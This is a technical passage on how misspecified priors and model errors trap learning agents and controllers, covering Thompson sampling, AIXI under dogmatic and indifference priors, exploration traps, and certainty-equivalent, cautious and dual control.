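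With Thompson sampling, the agent tries the second action in a given round with probability ε. A single trial would show which action is better, but choosing the safe action teaches the agent nothing about the second, so that probability never rises. In 90% of 100-round runs, the agent never tries the second action, even though it is the better one. Over 1,000 rounds its expected regret is about 316, compared with at most 500 if it always chose the safe action.

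An agent that always chose the action with the higher expected reward would never try the second action, whose expected reward is only 0.001. An ideal Bayesian planner would compare the half unit of reward it loses if a trial fails with the half unit it gains in every remaining round if the trial succeeds. At a probability of one in a thousand, the trial is worth making only if more than 999 rounds are left. If the planner declines at the start, it will decline in every later round too, because its belief hasn't changed and it has fewer rounds in which to benefit from a success.

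Designers often want a prior that rules out some actions. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, point out that Thompson sampling is expected to play an action less than once in T rounds if the prior gives that action less than a 1/T chance of being best. A news site with thousands of articles and few chances to show them can't test them all, so it needs a prior that rules most of them out. But if the prior wrongly rules out an article, the site doesn't show it and so gets no clicks that could correct the mistake.

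### Bounds on the cost of a wrong prior

Simchowitz and colleagues bound the loss for an agent that faces tasks drawn at random from some true distribution. Let δ be the total variation distance between that distribution and the agent's prior. If each task lasts H rounds and average rewards lie between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns at most

$$2H^2\delta$$

less in expected total reward than it would with the right one.

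The proof compares the two versions of the agent round by round. Given the same history, their probabilities of choosing any action differ by no more than the distance between their updated beliefs. On average that distance is at most 2δ, however the agent gathered its data. Over H rounds, the chance that the two versions ever choose different actions is therefore at most 2Hδ, and if they do, their rewards differ by at most H.

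With δ = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2 over 10 rounds and 20 over 100 rounds. Over 500 rounds the bound is 500, the total reward available, so it no longer constrains the loss.

A bandit constructed by Simchowitz and colleagues shows that the loss can grow with the square of H. It has one very good action hidden among many poor ones, plus a special action whose reward reveals where the good one is. Under the true distribution, the special action has probability δ of being the best, so an agent with the right prior occasionally tries it and then earns nearly the maximum for the rest of the task. The wrong prior reduces δ to zero, so an agent that holds it never tries the special action, has to guess, and loses close to H²δ/2 in reward. The researchers call the construction "rather contrived", and a typical wrong prior may do much less damage.

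Cai and colleagues measure the error in the prior differently and get a bound that behaves better over long tasks. For |A| actions and T rounds, with independent beliefs about each action, they show that average regret per round is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{|A|\log|A|}{2T}} + \sqrt{\frac{|A|}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu_*\,\|\,\nu)}$$

Here $\nu_*$ is the true distribution of an action's quality, ν is the agent's prior for it, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The first term is the loss from having to learn, and it shrinks with time. With two actions, it falls from 0.26 at 10 rounds to 0.026 at 1,000. The second term doesn't shrink, so a divergence of 0.02 adds 0.14 per round however long the task is. If the prior gives zero probability to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless.

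Cai and colleagues also give an example in which regret per round stays constant as tasks get longer. This is consistent with older proofs that Thompson sampling eventually learns to act well from any prior that covers all the possibilities, because those proofs assume a fixed problem as time increases, whereas the new example makes the prior worse as the task gets longer. The safe-option example shows both effects. With ε fixed at one in a thousand, total regret never exceeds 500, so the average per round falls towards zero. If ε were 1/T² in a task of T rounds, the agent would almost certainly finish without trying the better action.

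The safe option, the contrived example and the bound from Cai and colleagues all concern bandits, which have no state transitions. Simchowitz and colleagues extend their upper bound to Markov decision processes, where the prior is over whole environments, including their transition tables. The bound is most useful when an agent meets many short tasks and has a nearly correct prior over them. For a single fixed environment such as the five-state chain, the true distribution puts all its weight on one table, while a Dirichlet prior spreads its weight over infinitely many. The total variation distance between them is therefore 1, the maximum, whether the prior is weak or strong.

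### Optimistic and pessimistic errors

An agent that overestimates an action tests that estimate by trying the action. Osband and Van Roy explain that if an optimistic algorithm chooses an action that is not near-optimal, its estimate must have been too high, and the agent learns from the experience. R-MAX's deliberately false assumption about rarely tried actions works this way. A pessimistic error leads the agent to avoid the action, so it doesn't gather the evidence that would correct the error.

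An agent that overrates running pumps fast breaks some and then switches to slow, but one that underrates it may never find out. If an agent puts the chance of surviving a fast hour at 0.10, when the truth is 0.95, it never runs a pump fast and so never sees the evidence that would correct it, even if its prior is worth only one observation. Any belief below about 0.87 would have the same effect.

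An agent with an optimistic prior corrects its error only until it changes its decision. If the true chance of surviving a fast hour is 0.70, an agent that overestimates it stops running pumps fast when its estimate falls to about 0.87, where the estimate then stays. The remaining error doesn't lower the agent's return as long as the rewards and the slow row stay the same.

The optimism also has to last long enough. Osband and Van Roy found that in environments with a lot of randomness, BOLT sometimes settled its beliefs too quickly and kept losing the maximum amount. Optimism is also a poor policy when one bad test can end the run, as can happen when a forager eats the last of the food. But a sufficiently pessimistic prior, one that predicts ruin, can permanently deter even an ideal Bayesian planner from testing it.

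### The bad bootstrap

A weak prior reduces the risk of false confidence, but early bad luck can then create a pessimistic error even when the prior is correct. Suppose fast running is as safe as slow, and an agent starts with the correct survival probability, 0.95, but a concentration of only 1. If the first pump breaks in its first fast hour, which happens 5% of the time, the estimate drops to 0.475. The agent switches to slow and never switches back. With a concentration of 20, the same breakdown would lower the estimate only to 0.905, and the agent would keep running pumps fast.

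Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, call this kind of premature convergence a "bad bootstrap". They simulated chemotaxis, in which a bacterium follows a chemical gradient to food. The agent either kept swimming in the same direction or tumbled into a new one, and it learned its transition model as it went. When it acted only to reach its goal, its data came from the situations that mattered for the task, but its model could settle early on a poor solution. The agent then acted on that model and collected little evidence against it.

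Agents that acted only to gain information learned accurate and comprehensive models, but they also collected data irrelevant to finding food. Active inference agents, whose expected free energy combines gaining information with finding food, avoided bad bootstraps. Their models still differed from the environment, mostly in ways that didn't hurt their behaviour.

One experiment by Simchowitz and colleagues clearly shows the value of seeking information. Their agent had ten rounds and 20 actions, four of which gave little reward but could quickly reveal which action was best. Thompson sampling never chose those four, even with the correct prior, because none of them could be the best action. An algorithm called knowledge gradient, which scores an action by how much its result would improve the next choice, began with them even when its prior was wrong. However, with the wrong prior it chose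 evenly among the four, while with the correct prior it almost always went straight to the most useful one.

Information-seeking works only if the agent expects to learn something. The forager whose table held only 0s and 1s could not expect to learn anything about its state from any plan. A high concentration has nearly the same effect on an agent that seeks information about the table itself. At a concentration of 10,000, one observation can change a probability by at most 0.0001, so an agent that looks one step ahead expects almost no benefit from the test that would begin to correct its table.

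## An ideal Bayesian agent that expects ruin if it deviates

A false prior can trap even a much better reasoner than the learners on the chains and bandits, which had simple models or planned only a little way ahead. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is about as good a reasoner as anyone has defined. It considers every computable environment, updates by Bayes' rule and plans with unlimited computation. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad prior can make AIXI stick to almost any policy, however poor, because it expects ruin if it deviates.

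### How AIXI chooses

At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward from the whole history so far, so it needs no list of states and doesn't have to be Markov. AIXI's prior gives a positive weight $w_\nu$ to every environment ν that a computer program could simulate, and its predictions come from the mixture

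$$\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu$$

This mixture is AIXI's transition model, with the history in place of the state. AIXI picks the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ. Leike and Hutter scale values so that 0 means no further reward and 1 means the maximum reward at every step. No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly, but theorists use AIXI as a standard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments.

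The prior usually favours simple environments, those with short programs. A program's length depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of universal Turing machine. This choice matters little for an agent that only predicts a sequence, because a different machine adds at most a constant number of wrong predictions, but there is no such guarantee for an agent that acts.

### The dogmatic prior

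Take any computable policy π, such as "always do nothing". Let ν now be one particular environment, which behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent takes an action that π would not take, ν pays nothing at that step or any later one. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior corresponds to the mixture

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ε is a small positive number. The two weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows, and only their ratio matters. Because ξ is still part of the mixture, every computable environment keeps a positive probability, including the true one.

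While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes. That common factor cancels in Bayes' rule, so the relative weight of the feared environment stays at

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + \varepsilon/2} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

after one step or a million.

The agent then compares following π with deviating from it. If it follows π, both parts of the mixture predict the same rewards, so π is worth what it would be worth under ξ alone. If it deviates, ν contributes nothing and ξ can contribute at most 1, so deviating is worth at most

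$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

This is less than ε. Whenever the agent expects more than ε from following π, following it is the only optimal choice.

With ε = 0.1, the feared environment has a relative weight of about 0.909, and deviating is worth at most about 0.091. The agent therefore conforms as long as it expects more than 0.1 from the policy, even if another policy would actually earn close to 1.

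The dogmatic agent deviates from π only when it expects little from following π, because then it has little to lose. Suppose the best deviation is worth 0.5 under ξ alone. The agent values it at 0.5 × 0.091, or about 0.045, so it deviates only once it expects less than that from π. A smaller ε lowers this threshold further.

Leike and Hutter give an example in which the agent predicts a sequence of bits and earns 1 for each correct prediction. If the policy π predicts only every third bit correctly, a dogmatic prior for π limits AIXI to an average reward of 1/3, less than the 1/2 it would earn by guessing randomly. In a bandit problem, such a prior can keep AIXI choosing any given action with a non-zero expected reward.

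### Accurate predictions about the wrong actions

Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), reworks the proof in a way that makes the failure to learn easier to see. It pairs every environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π but gives no reward after a deviation. The prior puts weight 1−ε on the twins and ε on the originals. While the agent follows π, any evidence for or against an environment applies equally to its twin. The agent can therefore learn a great deal about its world and remain just as convinced that deviating would end its rewards.

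Under any prior that gives the true environment positive probability, a Bayesian agent's predicted value for the policy it follows converges to the true value. If the true value of π is 0.3, the dogmatic agent comes to expect about 0.3, which is well above the threshold of 0.1. Predicting π's rewards more accurately therefore makes the agent more firmly stuck with π, and its errors all concern actions it doesn't take.

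This failure differs from the zero-probability trap because the prior obeys Cromwell's rule. The probability of 0.909 is also not especially extreme. A single deviation followed by any reward above zero would rule out the feared environment, but the agent calculates that the test isn't worth the risk.

### A prior that makes every action equal

Leike and Hutter's indifference prior removes any reason to prefer one action to another. It applies to an agent that ignores everything after a finite lifetime of m steps. If the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, the prior works as if someone had tossed a fair coin in advance for each step. When the coin for a step came up heads, the environment receives the opposite of the action the agent chose.

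Each coin affects only one step, so working out past tosses wouldn't help the agent predict the next one. Whatever action the agent chooses, the environment is equally likely to receive 0 or 1. All action sequences therefore lead to the same distribution of observations and rewards, so all policies have the same expected value.

The agent's behaviour then depends entirely on how its program breaks ties. A program that takes the first action on its list will repeat that action for the agent's whole lifetime, which looks like inertia. One that breaks ties at random will switch erratically. The two agents have the same model and preferences, but an observer could easily attribute the difference in behaviour to their beliefs.

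Here too the truth has positive probability, since all m coins might have landed tails. But for m = 20 the probability of this is about one in a million, and no experience within the agent's lifetime makes the next coin more likely to be tails. If the agent lives longer than the m steps the construction was built for, the later actions have no coins, and the tie may break.

### A simulated agent that stays in its corner

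AIXIjs is a program that runs scaled-down versions of AIXI in a web browser. Its agents hold beliefs about which of a small set of environments they are in, and plan by simulating possible futures. Aslanides (2016) used it in *AIXIJS* to demonstrate a dogmatic prior on a grid, where agents normally search for a square that dispenses reward. The agent initially assigned a high probability, but below 1, to the squares next to it being traps. In a trap it would lose 5 points per step forever, while waiting in the corner it lost 1 point per step.

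There were no traps, but the agent sat in its corner for the whole simulation and never earned a positive reward. Aslanides omitted the reward plot because it was too boring. The trap probability isn't given.

A simple calculation shows roughly how high that probability has to be. Suppose a move leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise to an average reward of g per step. Waiting is better if

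$$p > \frac{g+1}{g+5}$$

For g = 10, the threshold is 0.73. In the standard AIXIjs grid, the dispenser gives 100 points three quarters of the time. An agent that went straight to it could average nearly 75 points, so the threshold is 0.95. An agent that still has to find the dispenser expects less, so a weaker belief in ruin is enough to stop it.

The demonstration also shows that "poor prospects" are relative to the feared outcome. The agent loses a point at every step, which is close to the worst it could do in the real grid. It still stays put because it expects to lose 5 points per step in a trap.

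### Are such priors too contrived to matter?

The dogmatic prior gives heavy weight to environments that punish any departure from one particular policy. An ordinary simplicity prior gives some weight to environments that punish deviating from "do nothing", but it also gives weight to environments that punish doing nothing, and the two should largely offset each other. To make the agent dogmatic, someone has to weight the prior heavily toward one side. Leike and Hutter call the machines behind both of their priors unnatural.

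Excluding these machines by a general rule is harder. One proposal is to accept a machine only if it can run an ordinary machine's programs with few extra bits, and an ordinary machine can do the same with its programs. The indifference prior does badly because its machine needs m extra bits to run ordinary programs, or a thousand bits for a lifetime of a thousand steps. The dogmatic prior does much better. Its machine needs only about $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ extra bits, which rounds up to 4 for ε = 0.1 and 10 for ε = 0.001. In the other direction, the extra bits include a description of π, which is short for a policy like "do nothing". The rule also requires someone to choose the ordinary machine. Markus Müller tried to define natural machines without such a choice, but failed because the probability distribution over machines he was looking for doesn't exist.

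The objection applies more to the details of the dogmatic prior than to the general problem, since every universal prior leads to a milder version of the problem. Laurent Orseau proved that for any such prior there is a computable environment in which AIXI eventually falls 1/2 short of the best achievable value and never recovers. He called this the "good enough effect". The agent decides that further exploration isn't worthwhile, and then the environment changes in a way that only exploration would reveal.

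Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example in which the agent does not expect ruin. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the other action always gives 0. Otherwise, that action gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on, with earlier steps more probable than later ones. The discount factor is 0.9. At the first step, trying the uncertain action once is worth at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores.

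Suppose the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will never give a reward is then about 0.99. One more trial is worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying it. If the action starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent loses half the available reward from then on. The dogmatic prior, by contrast, can stop exploration before the first trial, and its designer chooses the policy the agent gets stuck on.

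### Exploration when some mistakes are permanent

The usual remedy is to add exploration that doesn't depend on expected reward. With Thompson sampling that keeps each draw for a whole effective horizon, a dogmatic agent with ε = 0.1 would sample from the ordinary part of its mixture about once in 11 draws. Some of those draws would lead it to deviate, and the first reward it received after deviating would disprove its expectation of ruin. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that a Thompson-sampling agent's expected shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero, as long as the prior gives the true environment some probability.

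Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which shrinks over time. Under the dogmatic prior, it would favor the forbidden actions because they are informative. At ε = 0.1, a deviation that settled whether the feared environment was real would yield about 0.44 bits of information on average. An optimistic agent can also escape the prior's effect, because it gives more weight to environments in which deviating brings higher reward.

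Exploration usually has to last for several steps in a row, because occasional random actions can miss a reward at the end of a long path. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) nevertheless proposes adding random actions to Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts the values of its own actions. This brings the agent close to optimal in the long run, with a remaining gap that depends on how often it acts at random.

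Even with an ordinary prior and no traps, Thompson sampling did worse than the Bayesian agent in AIXIjs, and none of its 50 runs found the dispenser in the first 50 steps. The agent would guess a location and stick to the guess for 10 to 15 steps, although four steps on a tile were enough to rule that tile out with more than 99% confidence.

When some mistakes are permanent, a single one can lose the agent all future reward. Leike describes two environments with two actions. In one, the first action leads to maximum reward forever and the second to no reward forever. In the other, the two are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in gets only one choice, and no learning method can undo a wrong one. The 2016 proof that regret per step goes to zero under Thompson sampling therefore has to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

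The guarantee of eventually optimal behaviour is weaker than it sounds, because "optimal" means the best the agent can do from wherever it has ended up. In a trap where no action yields any reward, every action is optimal. In his thesis, Leike credits Toby Ord with this statement of the dilemma: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

Cohen and colleagues proved this formally for agents that eventually act optimally in every computable environment, assuming that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward for ever. If such an agent tried some course of action only finitely many times, there would be a computable environment that matches everything it has seen, but in which one more attempt would bring maximum reward for ever. To be optimal there too, the agent has to make that attempt. It must therefore keep trying everything, including whatever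 could destroy it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. The agent escapes destruction only if it eventually loses access to the means of destroying itself, which Cohen and colleagues count as incapacitation.

The proof reverses the reasoning behind the dogmatic prior. AIXI stays on its policy because of an imagined hell that it never tests, while these agents keep taking risks because they can never rule out an imagined heaven. Cohen and colleagues conclude that AIXI's habit of giving up exploration can be reasonable. That depends on whether the danger is real. The agent in the corner would have been right to stay there if the neighbouring squares had been traps, but an agent that never deviates cannot find out whether they are.

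Their own proposal, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a person. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. A mentor who deviated safely from π would give a dogmatic agent evidence it would never have risked collecting itself. But the mentor has to know which deviations are safe, and a mentor who always followed π would give the agent no evidence against its belief that deviating leads to ruin.

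## A controller that misjudges the effect of its own actions

The dogmatic AIXI agent is wrong about everything that would happen if it deviated from its policy. A simple controller can fail because its model has one wrong number, the one for how strongly its actions affect the system. Depending on the size and direction of the error, the controller may barely act, overshoot by more each time, or do almost as well as with a perfect model.

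### One wrong number

Let x be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and let u be the heating that a controller applies in one time step, with negative values for cooling. The room follows

$$x' = ax + bu$$

where x′ is the difference one step later. The number a is the fraction of the difference that remains if the controller does nothing, and b is the effect of one unit of heating. The controller knows a but believes that the effect is $\hat b$. To bring the difference to zero in one step, it solves $ax + \hat b u = 0$ and applies $u = -(a/\hat b)\,x$. The room responds according to the real effect, b:

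$$x' = ax - b\,\frac{a}{\hat b}\,x = a\left(1 - \frac{b}{\hat b}\right)x$$

The response factor, $\lambda = a(1 - b/\hat b)$, is what remains of the difference after each step. With a = 0.9 and a room that starts 10 degrees too warm, it gives the following:

| Believed effect | Response factor | Difference after 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Ten times too large | 0.81 | 8.1, 6.6, 5.3, 4.3 |
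| Half the true effect | −0.9 | −9, 8.1, −7.3, 6.6 |
| A third of the true effect | −1.8 | −18, 32, −58, 105 |
| Right size, wrong sign | 1.8 | 18, 32, 58, 105 |
| No control at all | 0.9 | 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 |

A controller that overestimates its effect tenfold acts so weakly that the room cools only slightly faster than it would without the controller. One that underestimates its effect threefold applies three times as much cooling as needed, then three times as much heating as needed, and each swing is larger than the last. Its behavior looks erratic, although it applies the same rule at every step.

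The swings grow when λ falls below −1, which happens once $\hat b$ is less than about 47% of b. Overestimates can't destabilise this room, because its temperature drifts back to the target on its own. In a system with a = 1.2, where differences grow by a fifth per step if left alone, an overestimate can also cause instability, because it makes the controller act too weakly to stop the growth. To keep that system stable, the controller needs an estimate between about 0.55 and 6 times the true effect.

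### Why small errors cost so little

Suppose that random disturbances with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2$ also hit the room at every step, and that the controller's cost is the average squared difference, with no charge for heating. With the true b, the cost is $\sigma_w^2$. With a wrong estimate, it settles at $\sigma_w^2/(1-\lambda^2)$ as long as λ lies between −1 and 1, so the regret per step is

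$$\sigma_w^2\,\frac{\lambda^2}{1-\lambda^2}$$

If the estimate has relative error η, so that $\hat b = b(1+\eta)$, then λ = aη/(1+η). For small η the regret is approximately $a^2\eta^2\sigma_w^2$, so it grows with the square of the relative error.

| Error in the believed effect | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| +1% | 0.008% |
| +10% | 0.67% |
| −10% | 1.0% |
| −20% | 5.3% |
| −50% | 426% |
| −52% | 1,925% |
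| −53% | Grows without limit |

The heating controller's regret is so low when its model is nearly correct because a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. The pump agent had only two actions, so its regret stayed at zero and then jumped as the error grew. The heating controller can vary its action continuously, so any error causes some regret, but a small error causes very little.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved a similar result for systems with many state variables and inputs. Certainty equivalence means fitting a model to data and then designing the controller as if the model were correct. Their first setting is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), in which the dynamics are linear, the controller has access to the whole state, and the cost is quadratic in the state and the action. If no error in the estimated dynamics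 exceeds ε, and ε is small enough, the extra cost is at most a constant times ε². The constant and the threshold for ε both depend on the system.

Estimation errors usually shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so a hundred times as much data cuts the error by a factor of 10 and the bound on the certainty-equivalent controller's extra cost by a factor of 100. For an earlier controller that Sarah Dean and colleagues designed to be robust to model error, the bound falls only by a factor of 10. But the robust controller has a guarantee at larger errors, where a certainty-equivalent controller might not be stable, so the better choice depends on how accurate the model already is.

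The proof relies on an exact formula for the extra cost of any stabilising controller. In one dimension, with K for the number that multiplies x to give the action and K* for its best value, the formula reduces for the heated room to

$$\text{extra cost} = \mathbb{E}[x^2] \times b^2\,(K - K^*)^2$$

The first factor is the average squared difference that the controller produces, and it grows without limit as the system approaches instability. The second factor is quadratic in the controller's error. When the error goes from −50% to −52%, the first factor almost quadruples, while the second rises by only 17%.

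The proven threshold can be very conservative. For a one-dimensional system with a = 0.9, b = 1 and equal weights on squared state and squared action, the theorem applies only if the error is below about 0.0011. Yet if the controller has the correct value of a, it keeps that system stable with any positive estimate of b, because the penalty on action prevents it from responding too strongly.

No single error threshold could cover every system. Mania and colleagues give the example of a system with a = 1 and a very small b. An error as small as b can reduce the estimate of b to zero. In the resulting model, the control input has no effect on the state, so no controller can stabilise it.

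The quadratic result also assumes that every part of the model is accurate. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) analyses controllers whose data vary in only some directions, so regression can identify the dynamics only in those directions. For a task of fixed length, its bound is proportional to the errors instead of their squares and contains a constant raised to the power of the number of steps.

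### Hidden states and Doyle's counterexample

In linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, the controller receives only noisy measurements, so it estimates the state with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next state from the model and the latest action, then corrects the prediction towards the new measurement. If the model has the wrong value for the actuator's strength, the controller applies the wrong action and the filter mispredicts its effect. The controller then bases its next action on a wrong estimate.

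In continuous time, an optimal controller that sees the whole state remains stable even if something multiplies its actions by any number greater than one half. The heating controller lacks this protection against overshoot because it has to wait a full step before correcting itself. In the 1970s, control engineers wanted to know whether LQG controllers had any comparable guarantee. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that they have none.

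His counterexample has two state variables, one input and one measurement. Let q be the weight on errors in the state, relative to a weight of 1 on the action, and let s be the intensity of the random disturbances, relative to 1 for the measurement noise. The optimal controller and filter have gains proportional to

$$c = 2 + \sqrt{4+q} \quad\text{and}\quad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+s}$$

The system becomes unstable if the real actuator is stronger than the modelled one by more than a fraction 1/(cd). This limit is 5.6% when q = s = 1 and about 0.09% when q = s = 1,000. It cannot exceed 6.25% for any choice of weights, and it approaches zero as q and s increase. An actuator that is slightly too weak can also destabilise the system.

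Engineers had often set a low penalty on control action, or assumed large disturbances, to make a design less sensitive to error. In this system, both choices make the design more fragile. Doyle added that such examples also exist for systems that are stable without control. He concluded that designers had to test the margins of each LQG design, which is a much weaker claim than that most designs are fragile.

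Mania and colleagues proved that extra cost is quadratic in model error for LQG control too, provided the system meets their conditions and the error is small enough. How small the error must be depends on the system, so the theorem doesn't conflict with Doyle's counterexample, which showed that no positive error is small enough for all systems. In the LQG theorem, the permitted error shrinks with the eleventh power of a number that measures the size of the system's matrices and gains, so the theorem covers only very small errors for designs with very large gains.

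### When doubt suppresses action

A certainty-equivalent controller acts in the same way whether $\hat b$ is a guess or a precise measurement. Suppose instead that the controller treats b as uncertain, with mean $\hat b$ and variance σ², and minimises the expected squared difference at the next step:

$$\mathbb{E}[x'^2] = (ax + \hat b u)^2 + \sigma^2 u^2 + \sigma_w^2$$

The middle term is the price of acting on an uncertain effect, and it grows with the square of the action. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

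$$u = -\frac{a\,\hat b\,x}{\hat b^2 + \sigma^2}$$

This is the certainty-equivalent action multiplied by $\hat b^2/(\hat b^2+\sigma^2)$. The controller applies 99% of that action when σ is a tenth of $\hat b$, 50% when σ equals $\hat b$, and 10% when σ is three times $\hat b$. Control engineers call this cautious control.

Caution can prevent the growing swings. If the controller underestimates b threefold, but the standard deviation of its belief about b is as large as its estimate, it halves its action. This changes the response factor from −1.8 to −0.45, so the room temperature still overshoots but settles quickly.

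Weak actions also teach the controller less. With Gaussian uncertainty and noise, each step updates the variance by

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} + \frac{u^2}{\sigma_w^2}$$

so the information gained is proportional to the square of the action. Take a = 0.9, x = 1, a true effect of 1, an estimate of 0.2, and variances of 1 for both the estimate and the noise. The certainty-equivalent controller applies −4.5 and on average sends the difference to −3.6, a violent overshoot, but the variance of its estimate falls from 1 to 0.05. The cautious controller applies −0.17, after which the variance is still 0.97.

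If the true effect also drifts, adding 0.05 to the variance at each step, the cautious controller ends the step less certain than it began. For the same difference, it will then act even more weakly and learn even less. This is called "turn-off", a term that dates back at least to Wittenmark's report *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971). Unlike the pump agent, which never ran fast and so got no evidence about fast running, a turned-off controller still gets some evidence, but it is too weak to keep up with the drift.

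According to DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), a set of lecture slides, turn-off usually occurs when the true effect or the control signal is small. The slides recommend cautious control for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly constant, but not for time-varying systems in general. If the effect is constant, the variance of its estimate can't rise and disturbances keep prompting the controller to act, so it normally keeps learning, if slowly. But if the estimate is exactly zero, the cautious controller does nothing, however uncertain the estimate is, so it gets no information about the effect and the estimate stays at zero.

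### Actions that serve as experiments

The cautious rule is optimal if only the next step matters. Over a longer period, a stronger action now may be worthwhile because it improves later ones. Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, works this out for an integrator (a = 1) with unknown b. The planner's state must include its estimate of b and its uncertainty, much as a Bayes-adaptive agent's state includes its counts. Feldbaum's term for this is dual control, because each action both steers the system and tests it.

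Dual control resembles cautious control when the system is far from its target, because even a cautious action is then large enough to be informative. When the deviation is moderate and the estimate is poor, dual control acts more strongly than either the cautious or the certainty-equivalent rule. When the estimate is accurate, all three rules are the same. In one simulation, the true b varied tenfold in size and changed sign halfway through. The dual controller handled this with little difficulty, alternating between caution and probing as b passed through zero.

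The exact calculation is feasible only for very simple problems, so engineers use approximations. Bar-Shalom and Tse derive separate terms for caution and probing, which lets a designer weigh the benefits of an experiment against its drawbacks. *Adaptive dual control* (2002) describes a simpler approach, which adds a term for the quality of the parameter estimates to the quantity the controller minimises.

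A controller can also learn the effects of its actions by adding random noise to them. In the LQR setting, Mania and colleagues show that a certainty-equivalent controller can do this while it runs, using noise whose variance shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$. Its total regret over $T$ steps then grows roughly like $\sqrt T$, which is close to the best possible rate. The earlier analysis, based on the robust controller, gave $T^{2/3}$. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is 1,000 at the first rate and 10,000 at the second.

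Åström also describes an auto-tuner that separates the experiment from the control. On request, it replaces the normal controller with a simple switch that makes the system oscillate by a limited amount. The auto-tuner measures the size and period of the oscillation, uses them to set the controller's parameters, and then restores the normal controller. Turn-off can't occur during the test because the size of the test action doesn't depend on the current estimate.

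A wrong sign is harder to correct without a test. No fixed feedback gain can stabilise an integrator if the sign of b is unknown, because any gain that works for one sign fails for the other. Nussbaum found a rule in 1983 that succeeds without estimating b. For an integrator in continuous time, it applies

$$u = x\,\theta^2\cos\theta, \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = x^2$$

While x is away from its target of zero, θ keeps increasing, and the gain swings between ever larger positive and negative values. Eventually the gain has the right sign and is strong enough for long enough to bring x to zero, and then θ stops changing. Åström warns that the control actions before that point can be quite violent.

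### Adapting to an error the model cannot explain

In the cases so far, the controller's model had the right form and only needed better parameter values. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) studies adaptive controllers whose model leaves out part of the system. Earlier proofs that these controllers were stable assumed that the designer knew an upper limit on the system's complexity and exactly how sluggishly it responds at high frequencies. Rohrs and colleagues argued that physical systems always have some fast dynamics that no practical model includes.

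In their main simulations, the controller treated the system as a simple first-order lag. The real system also had two fast, heavily damped modes. The controller had two adjustable gains, and it changed them continuously at a rate proportional to the output error multiplied by signals in the loop. It tried to make the output follow a reference signal:

| Reference signal | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
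| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Appears to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | Constant, 3.0 | Appears to settle, then becomes unstable |

At a frequency of 16.1 radians per second, the real system lags half a cycle behind its input, so corrections arrive when the error has reversed and make it larger. The adaptation increases the gain at that frequency until the loop becomes unstable. A designer can avoid part of this problem by keeping such frequencies out of the reference signal.

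Slow drift is harder to prevent. A persistent disturbance leaves an output error that the controller can't remove by adjusting its gains. The error and the signals in the loop have the same frequency, so their product has a non-zero average, which the adjustment rule keeps adding to the gains. The output can look steady for hundreds of time units while a gain drifts towards instability. A smaller disturbance only delays this. The time to instability varies with the inverse square of the disturbance that reaches the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time.

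Åström's commentary, printed with the paper, attributes the drift to uninformative data. A constant reference signal can't determine both gains, so a line of settings fits equally well, and disturbances push the controller along it. With a sinusoidal reference only one setting fits, but whether it is stable depends on the frequency. Some practical systems therefore monitor how informative their signals are, and add a perturbation or switch adaptation off when the signals are too weak. Åström compares this to the common-sense rule of not fitting a model to bad data.

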